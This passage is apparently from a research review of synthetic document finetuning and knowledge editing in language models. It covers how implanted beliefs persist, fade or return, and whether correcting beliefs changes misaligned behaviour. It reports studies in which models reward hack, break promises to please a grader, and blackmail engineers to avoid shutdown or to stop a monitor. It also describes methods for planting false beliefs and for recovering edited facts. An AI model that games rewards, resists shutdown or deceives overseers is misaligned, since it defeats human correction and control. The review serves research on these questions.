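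Sturgeon and colleagues' caveat about their own probes also applies here. A false claim might look true only because it agrees with everything in a long system prompt.

### What the adversarial probe detects

A false statement can resemble true ones in general and still differ from them in some detectable way, so Slocum and colleagues trained adversarial probes to look for such differences. They used SDF to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Their set of 60 facts also included 20 they had not implanted. They trained a linear probe to separate true from false statements about 59 of the facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact.

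The probe therefore had to find a direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths, even for a fact it was not trained on. If no such direction exists for a falsehood, a linear probe can't distinguish it from genuine knowledge.

The probes detected most of the false facts. They missed only facts implanted with SDF, namely those about every event after the cutoff and three of the five events before it. The events after the cutoff are a weak test because the model had never seen anything that contradicted the documents. The three earlier events are better evidence, since the model had probably seen reports of what really happened.

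The model does not necessarily disbelieve every fact that the probe detects, because the probe may be responding to some other property of the implanted facts. To find out what it responded to, Slocum and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. Some of the probe's strongest features responded to what is normal or conventional, and the probe counted these towards truth. The synthetic documents contained many more words for surprise than ordinary web pages did, because their generator tended to present each fact as unexpected but true. The probe could have picked out the implanted facts by this association with surprise.

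Someone can find it surprising that the platypus lays eggs and still firmly believe it. Similarly, a model could represent an implanted fact differently from ordinary knowledge while relying on it just as much.

Other features responded to conspiracy theories and false statements about history or geography, and one responded to impossible scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon. All of these features counted as evidence that a statement was false. The model may therefore represent some implanted facts much as it represents rumours or thought experiments, which would be closer to real disbelief. The analysis does not show how much each feature contributed to detecting any particular fact.

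The 20 implanted truths were meant to stop the probe from relying on signs of synthetic training alone. When Slocum and colleagues left them out, the probe detected more of the events before the cutoff, though it still often classified two of them as true. So SDF leaves traces even when the model seems to believe the fact. A simpler way to detect them is to ask an SDF model whether it has any surprising beliefs, because it often mentions the implanted one. Slocum and colleagues point out that an intelligent model that knew about SDF might use such traces to work out which of its beliefs to distrust.

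### Plausibility and size

The four classes are only a rough guide to plausibility, so Slocum and colleagues also measured it before training. They asked the model to rate each fact from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), and separately recorded the log probability it gave to the false answer in a two-option question. The ratings predicted SDF's success only weakly, while the log probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most tests. Here too, the model's stated confidence and its token probabilities were not interchangeable.

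Less plausible facts also needed more varied training documents. One egregious fact was a version of Wang and colleagues' claim about code that reviewers skip. After training on 40,000 different documents, the model's belief in it on open questions was 80%. Belief was only 50% when the same amount of training repeated 2,000 documents, although a similar cut in the number of different documents did not lower belief in more plausible facts.

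Open warnings had little effect, and neither did citing credible sources make a difference. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, but belief fell only for egregious facts. One version of the notice attributed the documents to "Makebelievistan". When asked, the model could recognise that such documents were untrustworthy, but it still learned from them.

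The researchers could prevent the belief completely only by training the model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend. They suggest that the model learned the facts as part of a role, so its ordinary answers did not change. The tests of depth measure how a belief behaves once the model has it, so a belief can do well on them even if the model had no good reason to adopt it.

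After SDF, belief in six of the facts stayed level or rose with model size across the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 (with its reasoning switched off) scored about 20% lower than Llama on some tests, possibly because Slocum and colleagues developed their procedure on Llama. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on synthetic conversations, and the largest, GPT-4.1 itself, showed the strongest belief. SDF worked just as well on a model first trained on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about the technique.

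### From implanting falsehoods to correcting errors

Slocum and colleagues did not test activation steering, so there is no comparable evidence on whether a steered fact would spread further than a prompted one or hold up better than one from SDF. They also set out to implant falsehoods, whereas a developer correcting an error would be implanting a truth. A true correction fits the rest of what the model knows, so scrutiny, which undermined the inverse cube law, should help it, and a web search should confirm it. But some errors are common misconceptions that appear often in pretraining text, and these may be as hard to displace as an oven temperature. The 20 true facts in the probing experiment served only as controls for the probe, so they don't settle whether true facts are easier to implant than false ones.

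The tests also don't cover what happens when training continues. Jose and Stastny adapted many of them for a model that passed them but still became misaligned after later reinforcement learning.

The table gives the results for the three methods. Unless it says otherwise, they are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | High, except for egregious facts | Low | High, except for egregious facts |
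| Causal implications and Fermi estimates | Fact usually spreads | Fact seldom spreads | Fact usually spreads |
| Warning about false training | Belief falls substantially | Low | Belief falls slightly |
| Critique of a text that states the fact | Belief falls substantially | Low | Belief holds, except for the least plausible facts |
| Four-turn debate | Model often gives way | Low | Belief mostly holds, less so for some egregious facts |
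| Longer reasoning (Qwen3-32B) | Not tested | Not tested | Little effect |
| Standard probe | Reads as true, except for the most egregious facts | Mostly does not read as true | Reads as true, except for the most egregious facts |
| Adversarial probe (Llama 3.1 8B) | Detects the false facts | Detects the false facts | Misses all events after the cutoff and three of five before it |

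## Whether the old belief comes back

Slocum and colleagues tested their models without further training. Developers usually train a model again before long, and a belief that withstands a debate may still disappear in the next round of training. The old belief could return because the intervention ends, because training for another purpose gradually removes the correction, or because someone deliberately restores it. A model can also lose the new answer without regaining the old one, and many experiments measure only the loss.

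### When the intervention ends

Prompts and steering don't change the model's weights, so the old probabilities must return once the prompt or steering vector is removed. No experiment is needed to establish this. The same can happen during a long conversation if the software drops the early messages that contained the correction.

Some software saves notes from one conversation and inserts them into the next. A correction saved this way lasts only because the software keeps adding it to the prompt. The software also has to retrieve the note at the right moment, and the model may still abandon the claim under pressure, as Slocum and colleagues' prompted models often did. An operator could also make steering permanent by adding the steering vector to a layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output, which would make the steering a change to the model's weights.

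A belief can also outlast a prompt if a developer trains the model while the prompt is present. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained each model with a prompt that described it as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When they removed this prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, the models still chose the trained belief more often than chance. The shift toward that belief was 44% to 88% as large as it was with the training prompt, so the belief depended partly on the prompt.

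### How later training erodes edits

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested how later training affects weight edits. They edited between 100 and 10,000 facts at a time using MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then fine-tuned the models, mostly on commonsense-reasoning questions unrelated to the edits. Some runs used LoRA or its variant DoRA, and others used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

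The table shows results for 1,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset on which an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's most probable one.

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 98.74% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31% | 84.74% | 98.98% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 81.22% |
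| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 24.74% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.38% | 46.52% | 10.22% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |

LoRA fine-tuning reduced the success of the edits from 93.23% to 50.45%, and full fine-tuning reduced it to 24.36%. The LoRA drop is the largest for that method on this dataset, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as the largest they found.

AlphaEdit's safeguard confines its edits to directions that little else in the model depends on. One suggestion is that this makes the edits vulnerable, because fine-tuning can overwrite them without disrupting the rest of the model. This may explain the Llama 2 results, but on GPT-J full fine-tuning barely affected AlphaEdit's edits and LoRA did more damage, so no simple rule about the type of fine-tuning fits all the models.

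In a few cases, unrelated fine-tuning even raised the edits' success rate. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, it rose from 77.85% to 81.22%. One edit was meant to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterwards. Cheng and colleagues think that edits made in one batch can block each other, and that erasing some lets others work. However, most of the edits they examined that worked only after fine-tuning had very common words as answers. Some of these may have succeeded by luck, because fine-tuning made the model favour common words.

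When fine-tuning erased an edit, the old answer did not always return. One edit changed the model's answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Another changed its answer for the origin of an Indian television programme to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model answered "India" again.

### Edited facts and facts from pretraining

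Fine-tuning can also damage what a model learned in pretraining, so edits might erode no more than other knowledge. Wen and Zhang (2025) tested this in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They took 150 facts that a model recalled with confidence, edited 50 and left the other 100 unedited. They then fine-tuned the model on web pages, short factual statements, film reviews or instructions, after removing text that shared keywords with the tested facts.

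GPT-2 XL retained about 80% of the pretrained facts after every kind of fine-tuning, and generally a smaller share of the edited ones. A smaller test on Llama-3-8B gave similar results. But edits made with MALMEN, which trains a separate network to compute the changes, lasted about as well as pretrained facts in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning. ROME's edits lasted poorly in those three but best of all when the fine-tuning text consisted of short factual statements like the edits themselves.

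The edited model lost the new answers more easily than the pretrained facts, even though it gave the new answers a probability above 99% and the pretrained facts about 60%. Wen and Zhang suggest this is because a model learns a pretrained fact from many different sentences and stores it across many layers, whereas an edit uses one wording and changes only a few layers.

This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The edited facts were more recent than the pretrained ones, were false, and contradicted something the model already knew. Any of these differences could have made them easier to lose.

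If edits are fragile because they sit in a few layers, freezing those layers during fine-tuning should protect them. Wen and Zhang found that it did when they trained only the layers of GPT-2 XL after the 40th. The edits then lasted as well as pretrained facts, though the model needed more training to learn the new task.

Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for Llama 2, where training only the unedited layers seemed to remove more edits than training all of them. Their evidence is doubtful because the success rates they compare against for training all layers, 98% and 90.55%, are identical to their main results for GPT-2 XL. Their main results for Llama 2 are between 48% and 66%. Compared with those figures, leaving the edited layers alone helped slightly, with 72% of 100 edits and 60.3% of 1,000 edits surviving.

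Later edits may also weaken earlier ones. *ForgetBench* (2026) retests old edits as new ones accumulate, because most benchmarks do not track how a single edit weakens with age.

All these models are small and old. The newest in the two erosion studies, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, behaved much like Llama 2. GPT-J and Llama 2 share the same basic architecture, but after full fine-tuning one kept nearly all its edits while the other lost most of them. This gives reason to doubt Cheng and colleagues' expectation that their results will carry over to other models because most share that architecture.

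### Do facts learned from documents last longer?

If edits fade because they are narrow, beliefs instilled by SDF should last longer, since the model learns each fact from thousands of varied documents. There is little evidence for this, and most of it comes from models trained on the documents before post-training. For example, Nutter and colleagues trained a belief in Nexus Research into a base model, and the belief survived their small round of post-training.

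Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, followed what a model had learned from documents through several later stages of training. They invented a shipping business whose dispatchers choose crews according to a charter, even when another crew would be cheaper. They trained a base model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about the charter and then gave it ordinary instruction tuning. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same crew.

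When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with decisions that put profit first. After this, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it recalled the charter's clauses about as well as before and was about as likely to state a preference for rules over profit.

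Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a Gemma 4 model. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

Knowledge of the charter therefore survived every later stage, but the disposition to act on it was easy to reverse. An experimenter who only asked questions about the charter would have concluded that the belief had lasted. This fits earlier work, cited by Jose and Stastny, in which the effects of alignment documents often did not survive post-training.

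It doesn't show an old belief coming back, because the charter was fictional and the model had no earlier view of it. There seems to be no direct evidence on the case most like a real correction, in which a developer uses SDF to override a factual belief in a finished model and then continues with ordinary training.

### Training a belief back

A developer who has kept the original weights can easily restore the old belief. For instance, removing a LoRA adapter restores the exact pre-SDF model. Without the original weights, someone could train the model on documents that assert the old claim.

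In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, SDF began to displace most pretrained facts after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so this might take a similar number. Removing an implanted falsehood might take fewer, because the rest of the model's knowledge supports the truth. Restoring a popular misconception that a developer had corrected might also be easy, because it already appears many times in the model's training data. The last two points are guesses that none of the SDF experiments described here tested.

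Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) provide the nearest evidence in *Layer of Truth*, a study of how repeated falsehoods affect facts that a model has already learned. They paired each of 52 simple facts with a false version, for example replacing the cheetah with the tiger as the fastest animal. They wrote both versions as news, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of text, then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on this text alone.

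The models gave the false answer more often when more of the training text was false. They gave it 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the text was false, 27% to 33% at 50%, and above 55% at 90% or more. (The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% upwards, which does not match these results.) The models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one without becoming less certain in between, and the switches were abrupt. With only false text, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

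The next batch of pretraining text could presumably undo a developer's correction in the same way, if it repeats the old error much more often than the correction. Ordinary web text would probably do so more slowly, since it does not repeat the same 52 claims over and over.

Churina and colleagues also tried to reverse the damage by replacing the damaged model's activation at one layer, at the end of the question, with the activation from a clean model. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases, but worked less well where the false preference was stronger. The clean activation may itself contain the right answer, so this does not show that the damaged model still stored the right answer.

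Reading the model's preference layer by layer gives a better clue. In one version of the 3-billion-parameter model, the early and middle layers still favoured the old answer, "cheetah", and only the last ten or so switched to "tiger". This pattern was not general, though, because across all 52 facts the middle layers had almost no preference on average.

A more direct test would be to train the damaged models on true text and see how quickly they recover. An earlier workshop abstract for *Layer of Truth* lists reversibility with clean data as a measure and describes ways of reversing the changes as work in progress.

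### Masked or removed

There are two main explanations for a correction that fails to last. The correction may only have masked the old belief, or it may have removed the belief and then faded because anything a model learns late and from little text is fragile. The difference matters to developers because a masked belief could resurface in some unusual context even without further training, and someone could still extract a private fact that had only been masked.

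Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that an edit masks the old belief. They trained one filter to undo 3,000 ROME edits and another to undo MEMIT edits. Each filter sets some of the numbers in an edited weight matrix to zero, usually under 10% of them. When the filters were applied to new edits, GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 went back to preferring the old answer in 68% to 82% of cases. The filters could not have stored these answers, because the facts were not in their training data.

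Holmov and colleagues traced the effect to attention. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and attention in later layers picks up that signal at the expense of the original fact. The later MLPs still work much as they did before the edit. The researchers think this is also why edits fail to spread, since the old fact and its connections are still in place.

The old answer can also return without any change to the weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (*The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, 2026) trained a prefix of 16 vectors to put in front of a question. On facts not used to train it, the prefix restored the model's top answer from before the edit in 80% of cases, averaged over three models and five editing methods. A prefix made of ordinary text tokens, which anyone could type, restored 49%.

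The formula for ROME helps explain both results. If a filter blocks the new value, or a prefix changes the key so that it overlaps less with the edited key, the unedited parts of the network can produce the old answer again. In MEMIT-edited models, Baser and colleagues found that the prefix reduced the edit's contribution by 64% to 87%. This reduction cannot fully explain why the old answer returns, because it was about as large for facts where the prefix failed to bring the old answer back.

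Some answers recovered this way may not be stored beliefs. The same prefixes raised the accuracy of *unedited* models from 35.8% to 55.1%, so they partly work by making a model better at recalling facts in general. Some answers are also easy to guess. A model that had never read about Danielle Darrieux might still answer "French" because of her name.

The erosion studies seem to support removal instead. If an edit only hid the old answer, wearing the edit away should bring that answer back. Wen and Zhang used ROME to change the developer of Windows Mobile from Microsoft to Apple. After two rounds of fine-tuning on web text, the model's top answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. Across their edits, the original answer rarely returned, and the model usually gave another answer of the same kind. They concluded that ROME is good at erasing old knowledge.

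The two sets of findings may be compatible. A ROME edit adds *v\* − Wk* to the matrix's output, so it subtracts the old value and adds the new one. If fine-tuning scrambled the new value but left part of the subtraction in place, the model would lose "Apple" without regaining "Microsoft", even though other layers could still support the old answer. A filter or prefix that weakens the whole edit would also weaken the subtraction, so the old answer could return. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the Microsoft example is weak evidence because the original model gave Microsoft a probability of only 0.26, compared with 0.20 for Nokia.

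### An experiment to separate the two

To tell masking from fragility, an experimenter needs to know what a model would do if it had never held the old belief. One way to find out is to invent facts about fictional people, split the facts into two halves, and train two small models from scratch on text that differs only in which half it includes.

The experimenter then trains both models on the same corrections to all the facts until they give the new answers with equal confidence. Each correction is an override for one model and an insertion for the other, so differences in how easy the facts are to guess cancel out. Next, both models train on unrelated text until many of the corrections have faded. Finally, the experimenter retrains each model on the old answers to a quarter of the facts it originally knew and tests it on the rest.

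| Measurement | If the old belief was masked | If recent learning is merely fragile |
|---|---|---|
| How fast corrections fade | Overrides fade faster than insertions | Both fade at about the same rate |
| What replaces a faded correction | The old answer, more often than in the model that never learned it | The old answer no more often than in that model |
| After relearning some old answers | Other old answers return without training | Other old answers stay lost |

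The last row matters most. If fine-tuning leaves part of an edit's subtraction in place, the model might not give the old answer at first, even though it still stores it. Relearning some of the old answers might remove what is left of the subtraction, much as Holmov and colleagues' filter generalised to edits it had not seen.

Running the experiment with both ROME and SDF would show whether masking happens only with narrow edits. To separate the effect of timing from that of method, the experimenter could also add the SDF documents halfway through pretraining in some runs. If those corrections lasted much longer than corrections made by adding the same documents at the end, then adding them late would be part of the reason they don't last.

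A version that takes less work could reuse Slocum and colleagues' models, whose implanted facts already include overrides and insertions. An experimenter could fine-tune these models on unrelated text and compare how quickly each kind of fact fades. The results would be harder to interpret, because the facts about events after the cutoff were often more plausible than the others from the start, so a model might keep giving those answers even after losing everything it learned from the documents.

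## Whether correcting a misaligned belief changes later behaviour

Most of the experiments on reversion use facts like the city where an engraver worked. Safety researchers care more about beliefs that affect how a model treats its developers and users. A model might believe that its training rewards passing tests by any means, that its developers don't mind deception, or that AI systems generally resist shutdown. These beliefs are misaligned if they lead the model to do things its developers don't want. Correcting one is useful only if the model then acts differently, including in situations nobody tested and after further training.

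### Beliefs and goals

A belief can be true or false, whereas a goal or value is something a model tries to achieve. The same belief can lead to different behaviour depending on the model's goal. Suppose two models believe that the program grading their code will reward them for finishing a task even if they lied to finish it. If one wants high grades and the other wants what its developers want, only the first will lie.

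*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* uses this difference to test whose preferences a model follows. The researchers used SDF to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then did a coding task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but they could finish only by breaking the promise. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

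| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward. The result was similar for beliefs about harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and EU law, while their choices in conflicts among those three changed much less. Training a model to exploit its grader had the same effect. On one style choice, it widened the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

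The documents had to give two authorities opposing preferences because a model's beliefs about one authority affected its beliefs about others. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. This ripple effect was reasonable, but it spoiled the measurement.

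The late version looks almost honest at 9%, but its goal probably hasn't changed. If it later learned that the grader rewarded something else, it would presumably break promises again. Correcting a belief can therefore improve a model's behaviour without fixing its goal.

### Beliefs that a model can state but does not use

In early runs of the same project, models reliably gave the implanted belief when asked but often ignored it in tasks. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, call this a saliency problem. They dealt with it partly by leaving out the document tag and web text that normally keep an implanted fact from coming up everywhere. Documents closer to the task also helped, such as ones about rewriting TypeScript services instead of programming in general. Putting the test's own prompts at the start of the training documents helped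 most, but it badly damaged some models as chat assistants.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar delay. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a Gemini with certain good traits. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Later versions did better on most, but not all, of the behavioural tests.

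These failures make negative results hard to interpret. If an implanted belief about the grader doesn't change a model's behaviour, the behaviour may not depend on the grader's preferences, or the task may not have triggered the belief. The fixes also limit what a positive result can show, because a belief that affects only tasks resembling its training documents has not spread far.

### Inoculating a model in advance

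Models that learn to reward hack, for instance by passing a coding test without solving the problem, can become more willing to deceive people, help malicious users and undermine oversight. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny think this happens because pretraining has already linked reward hacking with misalignment in general, so rewarding the hacking also strengthens the broader misalignment.

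Inoculation prompting tries to prevent this by adding a prompt during training, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learns to hack, but the hacking is no longer a sign of defiance, so learning it is less likely to make the model defiant elsewhere. This works only if the developer controls the training prompts. Jose and Stastny asked whether using SDF to teach a model the same message beforehand could protect it during training that the developer does not control.

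They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, set in a world where people value reward hacking because it reveals flaws that developers can then fix. One is a magazine article dated 2035 about a "Cooperative Debugging Paradigm". They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for hacking on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests.

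Before the reinforcement learning, the model seemed to have the new belief. Jose and Stastny adapted the belief-depth tests of Slocum and colleagues, and also asked the model to judge examples of the hacking it was about to learn. On every test, including those with hostile prompts and a debate, it approved of reward hacking more than the original model did.

The misalignment score was the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as an auditor and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could frame a colleague, or blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. After learning to reward hack, the models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. Models without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and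 five, so a separation this complete would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With an inoculation prompt and no documents, models that learned to hack scored about the same as models that never did.

These totals overstate the effect of the later training, because the documents alone raised the score in the blackmail scenario from almost 0 to about 0.9, which added about 0.09 to the average of ten scores before any reinforcement learning. Critics have called this type of scenario unrealistic, and Jose and Stastny repeated the analysis without it. Learning to hack then raised the average of the remaining nine scores from 0.265 to 0.298 in the original model and from 0.298 to 0.432 in the model trained on the documents, an increase four times as large.

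On this measure, there was little emergent misalignment to prevent, and the documents produced much more of it. Most of the increase depended on the hacking, since reinforcement learning on a version of the problems without loopholes raised the second model's average only to 0.334. That model also learned to hack sooner, but this probably doesn't explain the difference in misalignment, because models in both groups were hacking almost every time by the end, and misalignment stopped rising once they reached that point.

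Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment. Their sample article shows how this could happen. It begins with a famous case of reward hacking that "felt like a warning", then argues at length that such behaviour is not a symptom of misalignment. A model that learns to predict this text also learns to associate the two. Baines and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn imperfectly from synthetic documents that contain negations. Google DeepMind removed stories in which a character objects to something Gemini did and later comes round to it, because the researchers thought the signal was muddled. The sample article follows the same pattern, but with a whole field changing its mind instead of one character. Documents that never mentioned the old view would be a better test of whether SDF can inoculate a model.

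Inoculation prompting has had mixed results too. Jose and Stastny report that another group found it had no measurable benefit on the models they tested. One of the prompts also worked unreliably on the model trained on the documents, even though the prompt repeated the documents' message.

### Adding an association and removing one

Jose and Stastny ran a positive control to check that SDF could influence later learning at all. They wrote about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Reward hacking does not normally make Llama more consequentialist, but Llama gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical choices much more often after it was trained on these documents and then learned to hack. Neither the documents nor the hacking alone had a comparable effect.

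They conclude that SDF can insert a new association that shapes later learning, but at a similar scale can't override an old one. They cite an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) in which the association was also new. Documents linked certain cheese preferences with pro-American values, and later training on one of these traits brought out the other.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavioral Couplings* that such associations can stay hidden. They wrote 1,000 documents about each of three invented characters. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Training a model on the documents changed neither behaviour. But when they then trained the model to explain science in Ducky's style, it also began telling users to let their friendships fade. Across the three characters and two models, the character's second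 behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, and in none when the model had not seen the documents.

The links could also form a chain. When some documents paired the first behaviour with a second, and others paired the second with a third, training on the first produced the third in 64% to 100% of responses. The effect was fairly specific, since training on similar behaviours that were not in the documents produced the second behaviour at most 10% of the time. This specificity is less impressive for one character, who likes owls and acacia trees, because the instructions for the documents specified that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree.

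These results are further evidence that insertion works, and with far fewer documents than Jose and Stastny used. They also explain how a model can pass every test of its current behaviour and still respond badly to later training. They don't test whether insertion can override an existing belief, because the model had no earlier beliefs about Ducky.

Jose and Stastny acknowledge that their distinction is a simplification. The documents that failed to inoculate the model also inserted a new association between reward hacking and helpfulness. The two experiments also differ in that one tried to produce a change and the other tried to prevent one.

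*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports more success with inoculation in advance. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one inoculated model was misaligned in 21% of cases similar to the training data, against 49% for a comparison model. In less similar cases, the rates were 17% and 41%. Inoculation prompting still worked better in the similar cases and about equally well in the others. Newly coined words have few old associations, so this method may be closer to inserting a new belief than to overriding an old one. The later training also differed, so it is hard to say why this attempt succeeded.

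### Teaching a model why

Anthropic's researchers have had better results with documents about how an AI should behave. Their work began with the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training had not covered situations in which the model acts on its own with tools. They think that in those situations the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining to expect of AI systems, partly from science fiction. As evidence, they note that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

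Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test reduced misbehaviour, averaged over three scenarios, only from 22% to 15%. New training responses were then generated with a prompt that encouraged the model to reason about its values, and the prompt was removed before training. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Both sets of examples showed the AI making the right choice, so this result is the main evidence that reasons matter more than examples of good conduct.

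In a third set of examples, quite different from the test, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of the temptation examples, with the model misbehaving about 1% of the time. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The model misbehaved 19% of the time when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on Claude's values and character.

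They also used SDF to train a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning.

This training may have overridden the model's expectation that AIs misbehave, or it may have only inserted a belief that Claude behaves well, leaving the model's expectations of other AIs unchanged. Kutasov and colleagues found that, after this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. It matters because a belief about Claude helps only when the model takes itself to be Claude.

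The further reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness, which the documents had taught. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it, so their conclusions and those of Jose and Stastny could both be right.

### Effects that fade

The largest effect comes from adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs to the pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with these documents making up about 1% of the text. Before post-training, the model chose the misaligned one of two actions 9% of the time, compared with 45% without the documents. After post-training, and with a prompt asking the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 9% and 34%. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of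 training gave most of the benefit.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, tried this on a model about the size of o4-mini. Between pretraining and post-training, they trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents published by Tice and colleagues, and a second on documents about AIs behaving badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without safety training.

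On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In ordinary chat, the first two usually did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the copy trained on good behaviour. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, all three averaged about the same.

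If the models had acted on what the documents taught them about AI systems, the two sets of documents should have had opposite effects. OpenAI suggests that both sets mainly made alignment a more prominent topic for the model. Something similar may have happened in the o3 experiment, where documents about honesty lowered promise-breaking in the early version whichever side they said the grader was on. Tice and colleagues also found that a model given documents about bad AIs behaved better after post-training than one given no synthetic documents.

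*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on about 3,000 documents scored 77% on a test of compassion for animals, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after further training on only 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. The initial comparison was uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, but that makes it more surprising that the advantage was lost.

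### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once. The table compares the main ones.

| Experiment | What the documents taught | Amount | Model they went into | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny, main test | Reward hacking is acceptable | 200 million tokens | Finished | Rewarded hacking | More misalignment |
| Jose and Stastny, control | Reward hackers are consequentialists | 59 million tokens | Finished | Rewarded hacking | As intended |
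| Hahm and colleagues | A character has two habits | 1,000 documents | Finished | Taught one habit | The other habit appeared |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's values, and stories about good AIs | Varied | Base | Rewarded harmlessness | Improvement lasted |
| Tice and colleagues | AIs behave well | About 5.5 billion tokens | New | General chat and safety | Improvement lasted |
| OpenAI | AIs behave well | 340 million tokens | Base | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | Little effect on realistic tests |

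The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because Jose and Stastny's control succeeded with less than a third of the tokens in their main test. The amount could still matter for overriding a link learned from trillions of tokens in pretraining, which may take far more than 200 million to undo. Jose and Stastny limit their conclusion to the scale they tested. Kutasov and colleagues found that more documents generally meant less blackmail.

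The stage of training does not explain the difference between Jose and Stastny's two experiments either, since both started from a finished model. It may explain some of the side effects, because Nutter and colleagues found that SDF does more collateral damage to a finished model than to a base model. Repeating the inoculation experiment with a graft would therefore be worthwhile. *Narrow finetuning is different* suggests that what a model learns from a narrow set of documents is generally more fragile than what it learns in ordinary training. But adding the documents earlier is not enough, since OpenAI added its documents before post-training and still saw little effect on realistic tests.

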